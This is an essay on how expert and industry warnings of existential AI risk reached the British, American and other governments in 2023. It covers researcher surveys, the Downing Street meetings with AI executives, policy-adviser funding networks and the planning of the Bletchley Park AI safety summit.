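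The company heads' signatures mattered most politically, because the White House had relied on private-sector opinion when it played down the danger in 2016. Now the people leading the development of the most advanced systems were comparing the risk to nuclear war. They knew more about their unreleased models than any official did, and they were inviting regulation of their own products. Sceptics could answer that the warning also advertised the power of those products and might lead to rules that only large companies could afford. A signature is weak evidence that extinction is likely, but a politician who wanted to dismiss the idea as science fiction now had to explain why Altman, Hassabis and Amodei disagreed.

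G7 leaders had launched the Hiroshima AI Process earlier in May, so the statement cannot have started the diplomatic process, but it made the subject easier to raise in the meetings that followed.

### What did AI researchers believe?

The signatories were self-selected, so surveys give a better idea of opinion in the field. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. A smaller survey in 2022, about fourteen months earlier and before ChatGPT's release, had 738 respondents, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024).

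The researchers gave probabilities for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each participant saw only one of three versions of the question:

| Cause in the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
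| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. The answers barely changed between the two surveys, although ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement had all appeared in between. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a 2016 survey in which researchers had already given a median probability of 5%, the same as in 2022, to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction.

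Researchers did come to expect very capable AI sooner. Their combined forecast gave even odds that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. This suggests that the events of 2023 made researchers think powerful AI was closer, but not much more dangerous. Politicians were reacting to a concern that a good part of the field had held for years but seldom expressed in public.

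These numbers are shaky. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and the answers depended heavily on wording. Respondents asked about extinction through loss of control gave a higher median probability than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the general question includes loss of control. Respondents gave even odds of AI automating all tasks by 2047, but put the date for all occupations at 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

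The survey does not show that most researchers agreed with the campaigners either. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and more than half thought people's concerns about future AI risks were at least largely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Slower progress over the next five years, the survey option closest to the pause letter's demand, would have made about 35% most optimistic, while 38% preferred faster progress. But 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

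Later studies have mostly surveyed different people or covered different questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to basic AI safety concepts, which may explain some of the low estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer from an audience at Harvard was 40–60%, but the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covered AI's abilities, and its median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

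*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models gave a median answer of 10% to the 2023 question. Language models learn from what people write, so this is not independent evidence. Both this study and the Harvard study still use the 2023 survey as their point of comparison for human researchers.

### Governments in the spring of 2023

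The UK government published its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) on 29 March, the same day Bengio signed the pause letter, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The white paper proposed five principles on matters such as safety, fairness and transparency, which existing regulators would apply, at first without any new law. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that legislating too early would risk placing undue burdens on businesses.

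Officials planned a central team to monitor risks that no single regulator covered, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence and biological threats involving AI. In the July 2022 policy paper, the government had told regulators to set hypothetical risks aside. CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, published a researcher's comment that the plan was encouraging. The government did not say how low it thought the probability was. "Low" could include a 5% chance of extinction, a risk at which no government would license a nuclear reactor.

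The white paper called it "premature" to regulate foundation models specifically, including the large language models behind ChatGPT, because this might stifle innovation and slow adoption. But officials expected that no single regulator's remit would directly cover large language models. They suggested monitoring the compute that developers use to train them, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. A new Foundation Model Taskforce would help Britain build its own capability in the technology.

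Other authorities turned first to problems that their existing powers covered rather than the risk of extinction. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT at the end of March over its handling of personal data. In April China's internet regulator published draft rules that included limits on what generative AI could produce, and in May Britain's competition authority opened a review of the market for foundation models.

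The British white paper soon looked dated. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (2023), a London think tank, responded to the government's consultation on it with *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, which listed heightened concern about "societal-scale risks" among the major developments since March.

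## How did expert warnings reach heads of government?

In late May 2023 the British government was still answering questions about extreme AI risk by pointing to its white paper. On 22 May Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, replied to a House of Lords question about Hinton's concerns by describing a "proportionate" framework that would promote innovation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Two days later Sunak and the heads of three AI companies issued a joint statement listing "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed.

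Much of the contact that brought the subject to Sunak and other leaders was private, so the evidence is uneven. The table sorts the main contacts by the best evidence for each. "Official record" means a government or the UN published the information, or a leader stated it in public. "Named witness" means someone who took part has described the contact publicly. "Anonymous source" means a journalist reported the contact but did not name the source or gave none.

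| Date | Contact | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 or early 2023 | Executives of OpenAI and Anthropic brief the White House, then the British government | Anonymous source |
| Some time after November 2022 | Hinton briefs the British minister Alex Burghart | Anonymous source |
| February 2023 | Altman plays Sunak a faked recording | Anonymous source |
| 10 April 2023 | Altman meets Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo | Named witness (Altman) |
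| 18 April 2023 | Britain's signals intelligence chief and chief scientific adviser brief the cabinet | Official record |
| 4 May 2023 | Four company heads meet Vice President Kamala Harris and Biden | Official record |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Official record, but anonymous sources for what Sunak asked |
| By mid-June 2023 | Altman meets the UN's senior managers | Official record |
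| 20 June 2023 | Biden meets researchers and critics in San Francisco | Official record |
| 13 September 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement | Official record |

Some evidence is weaker because it is inferred from dates, jobs or money, and no participant has confirmed it. Most claims that funded policy networks swayed a head of government rely on this kind of evidence.

### Downing Street before the public warnings

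Henry de Zoete was well placed to carry a message from Silicon Valley to Whitehall. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he was a special adviser in the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013 and a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office's board from 2020 to 2024. He had also worked in Silicon Valley with Altman, according to *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation based on dozens of interviews.

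Dunn reports that when de Zoete arrived in Downing Street, he went to Simon Case, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant. He told Case that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently visited the White House and warned that they only partly understood their own models and the dangers these might pose. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. Even an official who did not believe AI could cause human extinction could be troubled that its developers did not fully understand it.

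Dunn does not name his source. The story may come from a participant, since Case was one of the two people in the first conversation and spoke to Dunn on the record about other matters, but that is a guess. The date is also uncertain. Dunn writes that de Zoete arrived in 2022, but the UK government's biography, *Henry De Zoete*, lists him as the prime minister's adviser on AI from 2023 to 2024. If Dunn is right about the year, the companies had warned the White House months before their well-publicised visit in May 2023.

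In February 2023 Altman joined a video call with Sunak and played him a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation) of Sunak himself. The date comes from Manancourt's 2024 Politico article, *How the UK has come to play a key role*. In Dunn's slightly different account, Altman sat down with the prime minister and played a convincing copy of his voice. Dunn wrote more than a year after Manancourt and may have relied on him, so the two accounts may not be independent.

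A forged voice can be used for fraud and disinformation, which are far less severe threats than an engineered pandemic or a system nobody can switch off. The demonstration may have made Sunak more willing to listen to larger claims, but it did not change policy quickly. The white paper published on 29 March, within two months of the call, described regulating foundation models as "premature".

The first of these British contacts on the official record was on 18 April, when Sir Jeremy Fleming, head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, spoke to the cabinet about AI. LBC's *GCHQ chief warns ministers at Cabinet meeting of AI risks* (2023) reports that Downing Street called Fleming's analysis of the risks "clear-eyed" but gave little detail. He may have talked only about hackers and hostile states. Still, the cabinet had treated AI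 as a security matter about two weeks before the public learned that Hinton had left Google.

### Hinton and the ministers

Hinton took his argument to Alex Burghart, then a minister in the Cabinet Office. One former official told Dunn that the government had at first worried about a "Terminator 2 scenario", in which chatbots went out of control and launched nuclear weapons. Hinton also thought that was a risk, but he was more concerned about persuasion. Someone in the room recalled him saying that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol in January 2021 "just from tweeting", and asking what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do.

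The argument helped politicians imagine how people could lose control of AI without robots being involved, since a system that can persuade people does not need hands or a connection to a missile silo. It also shows that "existential" was a loose description of what ministers heard, because a mob at a parliament is a political disaster that a country can survive.

Dunn says the meeting took place "shortly after" ChatGPT's launch. If that means the winter of 2022–23, Hinton was warning a British minister while he still worked at Google, months before he warned the public. If it means the following spring, the briefing was part of the wave of attention that followed his resignation.

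Hinton's later contacts are better documented. Electronic Specifier's *Secretary of State Chloe Smith meets with ‘godfather of AI’* reports a discussion between Hinton and Smith, who was technology secretary while Donelan was on maternity leave. Smith also hosted senior AI industry figures at Downing Street. The UK government's *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators* records that she asked them how Britain could lead in tackling AI risks.

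*‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023) reported on 4 May that, according to Hinton, the White House had sought his advice since he left Google. This doesn't show that Biden himself wanted to hear from Hinton or that Hinton's advice changed anything.

### The meeting of 24 May

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei came to Downing Street together on the evening of 24 May. The official account, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), is a joint statement, so both sides agreed to its wording. They discussed risks ranging "from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", voluntary safety measures that the laboratories were considering, and international collaboration on regulation. The rest of the statement is optimistic about public services and scientific breakthroughs, and it presents the white paper as the government's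 approach. Even so, Blewett (2023), in *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears*, noticed that Sunak's tone had hardened.

Two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME who raised what, which the joint statement leaves out (*Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*, 2025). After a polite conversation about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised the executives and their advisers by saying that he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

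That declaration must be the Center for AI Safety's statement, which appeared on 30 May, six days after the meeting. TIME does not explain the discrepancy. The meeting's date is firmly established, because the government published its account the same day and TIME puts the meeting about three weeks before Sunak's speech on 12 June. Sunak probably did not mean the March pause letter, because none of the three executives had signed it.

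Two explanations remain. The Center for AI Safety gathered and verified signatures before it published the statement, so the three men may already have signed it, and Sunak or an aide may have seen the text in advance. Alternatively, TIME's sources, recalling the meeting long afterwards, may have wrongly connected it with a document that became famous the following week. This second explanation is probably the safer assumption, since it requires only ordinary forgetfulness. The first would mean that Downing Street knew of the statement before the public did, which is possible given how closely its advisers were dealing with the companies.

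Publication of the extinction statement cannot have put existential risk on the agenda for 24 May, because an official document from that day already mentions the subject.

The accounts also differ on who first talked about a summit. According to TIME, Sunak invited the executives to one. Ritchie and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the executives argued that Britain could lead an international meeting on AI governance. Both could be true of the same conversation, and the official text only calls Britain "well placed to lead the international discussion". Sunak also obtained a promise of early access to the companies' models. He announced it in London on 12 June, where he told the audience, "The very pioneers of AI are warning us."

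### Washington, Tokyo, Brussels and the UN

On 4 May Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and Biden joined them briefly. The White House's public account focused on transparency, testing and the security of AI products. On 20 June Biden met outside experts in San Francisco, including Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial analysis software. He was therefore hearing about present as well as future harms, and from people who did not run AI companies.

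Altman had met Kishida in Tokyo on 10 April, less than six weeks before the Japanese prime minister hosted the G7 summit in Hiroshima, where the leaders launched their AI process. Kishida would have had reason to raise AI even without a visit from OpenAI, because ChatGPT had been in the news for months and the G7's digital ministers were already due to meet in Japan at the end of April. In May Altman toured Europe and met Sunak, Emmanuel Macron of France, Pedro Sánchez of Spain and Olaf Scholz of Germany.

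At a press briefing in June, a reporter asked Guterres whether he had spoken to the AI companies. He replied that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently attended a meeting of his Senior Management Group, the UN's top officials, together with several other experts. Guterres also said, according to the transcript published as the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, that he found it interesting that those at the front line of AI development were the first to say that regulation was needed, but that it was unclear what some of them meant by it.

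Guterres opened that briefing by saying that the alarm bells over generative AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it", and that the world must take their warnings seriously. He then turned to the subject of the event, the hate and lies already spreading on digital platforms. He saw the central danger as the possibility that AI might remove human agency. For years he had called for a ban on weapons that kill without human control, so the developers' warning fitted a concern he already had.

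Von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September. She could have known of it without a private briefing, because it had been public for more than three months. It was also short enough to quote in full, unlike the pause letter. The EU had by then been negotiating its AI Act for more than two years, so the quotation gave a new justification for work already under way.

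### Whose advice Britain took

Several people who shaped British policy in 2023 came from technology rather than the traditional civil service. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser to the technology department and its predecessor, was a leading figure behind the Bletchley summit and helped found the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). He left in August 2024 after two years, so he joined at about the time of the 2022 policy paper that set hypothetical risks aside.

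Matt Clifford, who ran a company that helps people found technology start-ups, became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, and TIME credits him with leading the negotiations there. When Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to run the Foundation Model Taskforce in June, he knew what kind of advice he would get, because Hogarth had signed the pause letter and argued publicly for slowing the race to build highly capable AI.

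Meanwhile, the older advisory bodies were losing their role. The AI Council, a group of academics and business people that had advised ministers since 2019, met for the last time on 21 June. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2023), sixteen members discussed AI safety research, the government's own use of AI and risks to democracy. An official explained that the department wanted a more flexible structure that would let it consult experts as needed.

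Two weeks earlier one of those members, Neil Lawrence, had written to Smith to object to the direction of the debate. Lawrence was a professor of machine learning at Cambridge and interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body. In his letter, Lawrence (2023) supported the white paper, urged ministers to use the practical remedies already in progress, such as the Online Safety Bill, and warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats".

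Nothing in the minutes suggests that the council was closed as punishment for such views, and the department invited members to stay on as individual advisers. The decline had probably begun earlier. A former senior CDEI official told The Record that by the time the centre was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, the government was no longer invested in its work. Dunn describes at least half a dozen units competing for money and staff, none with clear authority over AI. When departments cannot settle who is responsible, an adviser with direct access to the prime minister has a large advantage.

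Companies also disagreed in private. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then chief lobbyist for Meta, had complained about the focus on safety because it was "putting people off AI". Sunak had in effect sided with the companies that were warning about AI's dangers over Meta.

### Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

Some critics traced the advice to a common source of money and ideas in and around effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. Part of the movement gives great weight to preventing human extinction, for reasons similar to Bostrom's calculation about future lives. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation close to the movement, got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

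Politico's autumn 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that it said Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Horizon placed more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and paid their salaries, as American law allows. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

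The three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, was proposing licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked at the departments of defence, state and homeland security.

The grants to research institutions were much larger. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $97 million in two instalments. The RAND Corporation, an old and influential think tank, received $15.5 million in April and May 2023 to study AI and biosecurity. That April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, circulated a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had both worked in the Biden White House.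 Matheny oversaw policy on technology and national security there, and later joined a trust connected with Anthropic.

The people involved rejected the suggestion of a hidden campaign. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said the organization was not actively involved in choosing or placing fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. RAND and the Georgetown centre said donors did not influence their findings. Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic, promised to put any returns into philanthropy. The senators' offices that replied said the senators or their permanent staff made or supervised the decisions.

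Part of this seems to conflict with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest in congressional fellows working on subjects in which their funders had a stake. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown because Washington had so few staff who understood the technology.

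Almost all of this evidence concerns Congress, agencies and think tanks. None of it shows a fellow briefing Biden or changing his mind. Matheny and Alstott had been close to presidential policy before 2023, so people in the White House probably already knew the argument about catastrophe, but that is an inference from their careers. Politico asserts that in Britain, researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks largely dominated efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it gives no names or numbers to support this.

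The clearest route from funders to heads of government ran through the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety organised in spring 2023. Open Philanthropy had granted the center $5.2 million late in 2022. Guterres cited the statement and von der Leyen quoted it. The statement and its signatories were public, but few listeners would have known who had paid for much of the organiser's work.

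### What moved the leaders?

One account is that company chiefs brought the warnings to heads of government. They had access that few others had, and Altman met Sunak, Kishida, Macron, Scholz and the UN's senior managers within a few months. Sunak and Guterres both justified their concern by citing the people who built the technology. But the timing in Britain fits this account poorly, since Altman's demonstration came before the white paper and did not prevent it. Altman also met several leaders who did not respond as Sunak did. Only Britain organised a world summit around the risks of frontier AI, so something about Britain must explain the difference.

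The timing points more strongly to independent scientists. Hinton's resignation became public at the start of May, and by the end of the month the phrase "existential threats" had appeared in an official British text. But Lawrence, who was also a distinguished scientist and held official advisory posts, told ministers the opposite with little apparent effect, so scientific standing alone cannot explain whom Sunak believed.

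The remaining possibility is that officials and leaders were already looking for such a cause. People at Downing Street were interested in AI before ChatGPT was released. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day there in July 2019 and recruited scientists and technologists to advise the prime minister directly. De Zoete had worked with Cummings at the Department for Education and on the campaign to leave the European Union. According to Dunn, de Zoete sought out the companies' warning himself, and according to TIME, Sunak was the one who turned the conversation of 24 May to risk. Dunn also argues that Britain had little choice but to seek a role in convening discussions, because it had no leading model of its own.

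The most detailed testimony about Sunak's thinking from a named source partly supports this account. Clifford told Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in November that by the summer Sunak had noticed three things: existing systems had surprised their creators, much more powerful ones would arrive in 2024, and nobody could predict what they would be able to do (*Oral evidence*, 2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected the next models to cost 10 to 100 times as much, or $600 million to $6 billion. Clifford was Sunak's appointee and was defending the summit a week after it ended, so he had good reason to make the decision look carefully considered. But his argument does not depend on Hinton's authority or on a signed declaration.

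The third account depends on the companies, because only they knew how much they planned to spend and how often their models had surprised them. De Zoete, too, had been passing on what executives told the White House. The account therefore explains the warnings' reception in London better than their origin. On the present evidence, the companies supplied most of the content, Hinton made it harder to dismiss as advertising, and a receptive prime minister's office turned it into policy. Minutes of the early briefings could change this conclusion, especially if they showed that officials asked about extinction before anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic mentioned it.

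Events under the next government also suggest that the listener mattered. According to Dunn, Hassabis had briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. In November 2024 he addressed the cabinet of Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, and presented AI as a source of economic growth and a faster, more productive state. Starmer's ministers had spent their first months discovering how hard it was to govern with little money, and Case, who was there, remembered "real enthusiasm".

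## Why did Britain decide to host an AI safety summit?

Britain announced the summit during Sunak's visit to Washington on 7 and 8 June 2023. The government has not published a record of how it made the decision. The idea was probably forming by 24 May, when Sunak raised it with the AI executives in Downing Street, according to TIME. The extinction statement of 30 May then gave him a reason he could cite in public. The government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the experts' warning from the week before.

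Britain seems to have decided to hold a summit before settling exactly what it was for. The announcement said the meeting would take place in Britain that autumn and would "consider the risks of AI, including frontier systems", but gave no date, venue or guest list. Two months later, the law firm Akin Gump noted in *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) that the date and the invitations were still open, and that nobody outside government knew who was in charge or what the meeting should produce.

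### The motives on record

The economic motive is the easiest to document, because ministers stated it repeatedly. In the June announcement, the government said that the AI sector contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people, and that the American data company Palantir would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development. The country badly needed growth. Ritchie and colleagues cite the official budget forecaster's concerns about weak productivity and stagnant business investment. ITPro Today reported that observers saw the summit as an attempt to regain influence and "a blatant economic calculation".

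Sunak linked economic growth to AI safety in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June. He spent most of it telling technology companies why they should choose Britain, and said growth was one of his five priorities. He argued that leading on AI also meant leading on AI safety, and said he wanted Britain to be both the intellectual and the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He did not explain how this would attract business, but companies would presumably want staff near the people who wrote the rules and ran the tests.

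Calling Britain a "home" for AI regulation overstated government policy. Ministers had no immediate plans to regulate foundation models and left an AI bill out of the legislative programme that November. For the time being, Britain offered a place to meet and a team to test models.

Brexit gave Britain a reason to want a role in international AI policy. Britain had lost its vote on the EU's AI Act, which would set the rules for a large market next door, so it needed another route if it wanted a say in how other countries handled AI. The government said that leaving the EU also allowed it to act "more quickly and agilely", but Brexit did little to make such a role possible, since EU members can host summits too. France hosted a later one in the same series in 2025.

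DeepMind's presence in London made the bid more credible, and OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened offices there. Hassabis and Amodei both endorsed the summit in the June announcement. But a day after Sunak's speech, two senior politicians warned that Britain depended too heavily on DeepMind, an American-owned company.

In *A New National Purpose* (2023), Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, saw a "golden opportunity" for British leadership but thought the country was in danger of missing it. Britain had 1.3% of the combined computing power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. The £100 million set aside for the Foundation Model Taskforce was less than a tenth of DeepMind's annual budget.

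Blair and Hague proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, that would test the most capable models and work out how to control them. It would eventually become the "brain" of an international regulator. They argued that nobody yet knew how to establish that an advanced model was safe, so a regulator would have to do research as well as enforce rules. They expected the US government to hesitate to do this research itself and thought the EU lacked the necessary experts, so they saw an opportunity for Britain.

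Tony Blair and William Hague were wrong about American hesitation, because the US government confirmed plans for its own safety institute shortly before the Bletchley summit. Their paper came out six days after Britain announced the summit, so it cannot have prompted the decision. But it showed that prominent figures in both main parties supported hosting a summit on AI safety, which lowered the political risk for Sunak.

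The evidence that the coming election influenced Sunak's choice is mostly circumstantial and inconclusive. He had become prime minister in October 2022 without a general election and had to hold one by January 2025. A summit would let him appear as an international leader on a subject he knew, since he had extensive connections in Silicon Valley. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill credited him with attempting global leadership.

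There is better evidence that Sunak took the danger seriously. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported in October 2023 that he was urging other governments to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". He also invited China to the summit, although members of his own party objected. If he had wanted only investment and publicity, he could have held a meeting about the benefits of AI, which would have been much easier.

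Sunak's concern did not lead him to sacrifice much at home. According to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers delayed their response to the white paper consultation to take account of the summit. A sceptic could explain the choice of subject without assuming that Sunak was worried. The OECD, the G7 and the EU were already working on ethics, discrimination and rules for AI products, while no government had yet claimed extreme risk as its own subject, so a country looking for a distinctive role had good reason to choose it.

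The desire for growth and influence is probably enough to explain why Britain wanted to host a meeting on AI, but it explains less well why Sunak kept pressing for explicit language about catastrophe when a vaguer text would have been easier to negotiate. Most plausibly, he found the warnings convincing and also saw that acting on them internationally would require little of Britain and might benefit it greatly.

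### How the agenda narrowed

On 10 August the government named Clifford and Jonathan Black as the prime minister's representatives, or "sherpas", to negotiate with other governments before the summit. Both came from outside the department responsible for AI. Clifford, the start-up investor, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research. Black was a civil servant on leave at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. In September Clifford became vice-chair of the taskforce, to connect its research with the summit.

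The summit's stated subject became more specific over the summer. In June it was the risks of AI, "including" frontier systems. The UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, dated 24 August, changed this to the risks of AI "especially" at the frontier. On 4 September the government said the summit would focus on risks that the most powerful systems created or made significantly worse, such as a model giving more people access to information that could undermine biosecurity. Officials then narrowed the main subjects to misuse and loss of control.

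The September announcement also set out five objectives:

1. Reach a common understanding of the risks of frontier AI and why they require action.
2. Agree on how countries would continue to work together on them.
3. Identify what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer.
4. Find subjects for joint research, including evaluations and new standards.
5. Show how safe AI could benefit people around the world.

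The objectives did not include a treaty, a legal limit on training or the pause that campaigners had demanded in March. The third concerned what organisations, mostly the AI companies, should do, and left open whether any government would make them do it. Clifford later told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda.

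The summit's scope was narrower than the UK government's own definition of AI safety. The government's introduction to the summit defined AI safety as preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether the harm was deliberate or accidental, physical, psychological or economic, and whether it affected one person or the whole world. That definition covers the harm caused by a recruitment program that unfairly rejects women. Officials said they did not mean to minimise such harms, but left them out of the summit to avoid duplicating work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere.

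This was a reasonable division of labour for a two-day meeting, and *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the scope as precisely defined. But the division relied on the other processes to deal with the remaining harms, and Britain could not ensure that they would. Officials also included certain narrow systems with dangerous abilities, because they could not be sure that the riskiest AI of the future would be general-purpose. A specialised tool for designing proteins, for instance, might be more useful than a chatbot to someone making a toxin.

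By November the programme was somewhat broader than this outline. It included a session on the risks of integrating AI into society, where British researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice to people who appeared to be working class. Clifford told the MPs that he considered bias a safety risk, and that one of the big unanswered questions after the summit was how broadly to define safety.

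### The invitation to China

In June the government had spoken of working with "likeminded allies", which did not suggest that China would be included. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2023) wrote that the biggest decision facing the organisers was whether to invite China or hold a more exclusive meeting for the G7 and other countries committed to liberal democracy.

Supporters of inviting China had a strong practical argument, which Garfinkel and Heim set out in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* after a workshop at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. If China developed dangerous models without adequate precautions, every other country would be at risk, and restrictions on chip exports would probably only delay this. China did not belong to the OECD or the G7, and American-led meetings would probably leave it out too. It would also be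 more likely to accept international rules it had helped write, so inviting it to a later summit might achieve much less.

Garfinkel and Heim also reported objections to inviting China. Other participants might become less enthusiastic, the meeting might produce more disagreement, and people might avoid sensitive subjects with Chinese officials in the room. At least one expert at the workshop opposed the invitation. Garfinkel and Heim thought smaller side meetings could partly solve these problems.

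Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, objected to China's invitation for a different reason. In a letter quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, she argued that Beijing saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security". She pointed out that Britain had decided in 2020 to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks, and thought the same concerns should have guided the invitations. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* reports that, about a week before the summit, she asked Sunak to withdraw the invitation.

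In June, Blair and Hague had argued that no government would want AI to create serious risks it could not control, and that the Chinese Communist Party also wanted controllable AI, if sometimes for very different reasons from Britain's. Their argument is persuasive for a model that escapes human control or helps a terrorist make a virus, since either would threaten China too. It does not address Truss's concern about what the Chinese state might do with AI that worked as intended. The British agenda concentrated on dangers that China shared, which made it easier to invite China, whether or not the organisers planned it.

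The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, visited Beijing on 30 August and said that isolating China would be a mistake, but the terms of the invitation remained in dispute. On 17 September *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial in the state-run China Daily, made clear that a partial role would cause offence. Two days later Cleverly publicly confirmed the invitation. He said Britain could not protect its people from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading countries in the technology, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*.

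China's attendance remained uncertain for another month. In late October Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said that China had accepted but "we’ll wait to see everyone who actually turns up", according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*. Dowden had earlier announced the removal of Huawei's equipment. Sunak acknowledged the objections but said there could be no serious AI strategy without at least trying to engage the leading AI powers, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). On the eve of the summit, The National (2023) reported that China was expected to send Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology.

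The organisers dealt with the conflicting demands by dividing the programme. China would take part fully on the first day and join a meeting of ministers from all participating countries on the second. A separate session on the second day, chaired by Sunak, would bring together "like-minded" countries and AI companies to discuss testing models for security risks. Clifford told the MPs that the organisers had always planned the separate session and that it did not reflect a disagreement with China. He also gave the practical reason that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it.

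This arrangement let China join the general discussion but kept it out of the talks on the most sensitive tests. It was close to the solution Garfinkel and Heim had suggested, but fell short of the full participation China Daily had demanded.

### A small summit or a UN process?

In his June speech Sunak compared the summit to COP, the UN's climate conferences. But every country that has joined the UN climate treaty can take part in a COP, whereas Britain chose who came to Bletchley Park. It wanted a small group of countries, companies, academics and civil society organisations that had "already done thinking in this area".

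The main advantage of a small summit was speed. It took place less than five months after Britain announced it, and formal talks with other countries began only eight weeks beforehand. With more powerful models due in 2024, Clifford worried that UN processes "traditionally take a long time". A small meeting also allowed ministers to meet company executives, which mattered because the companies controlled access to the models governments wanted to test.

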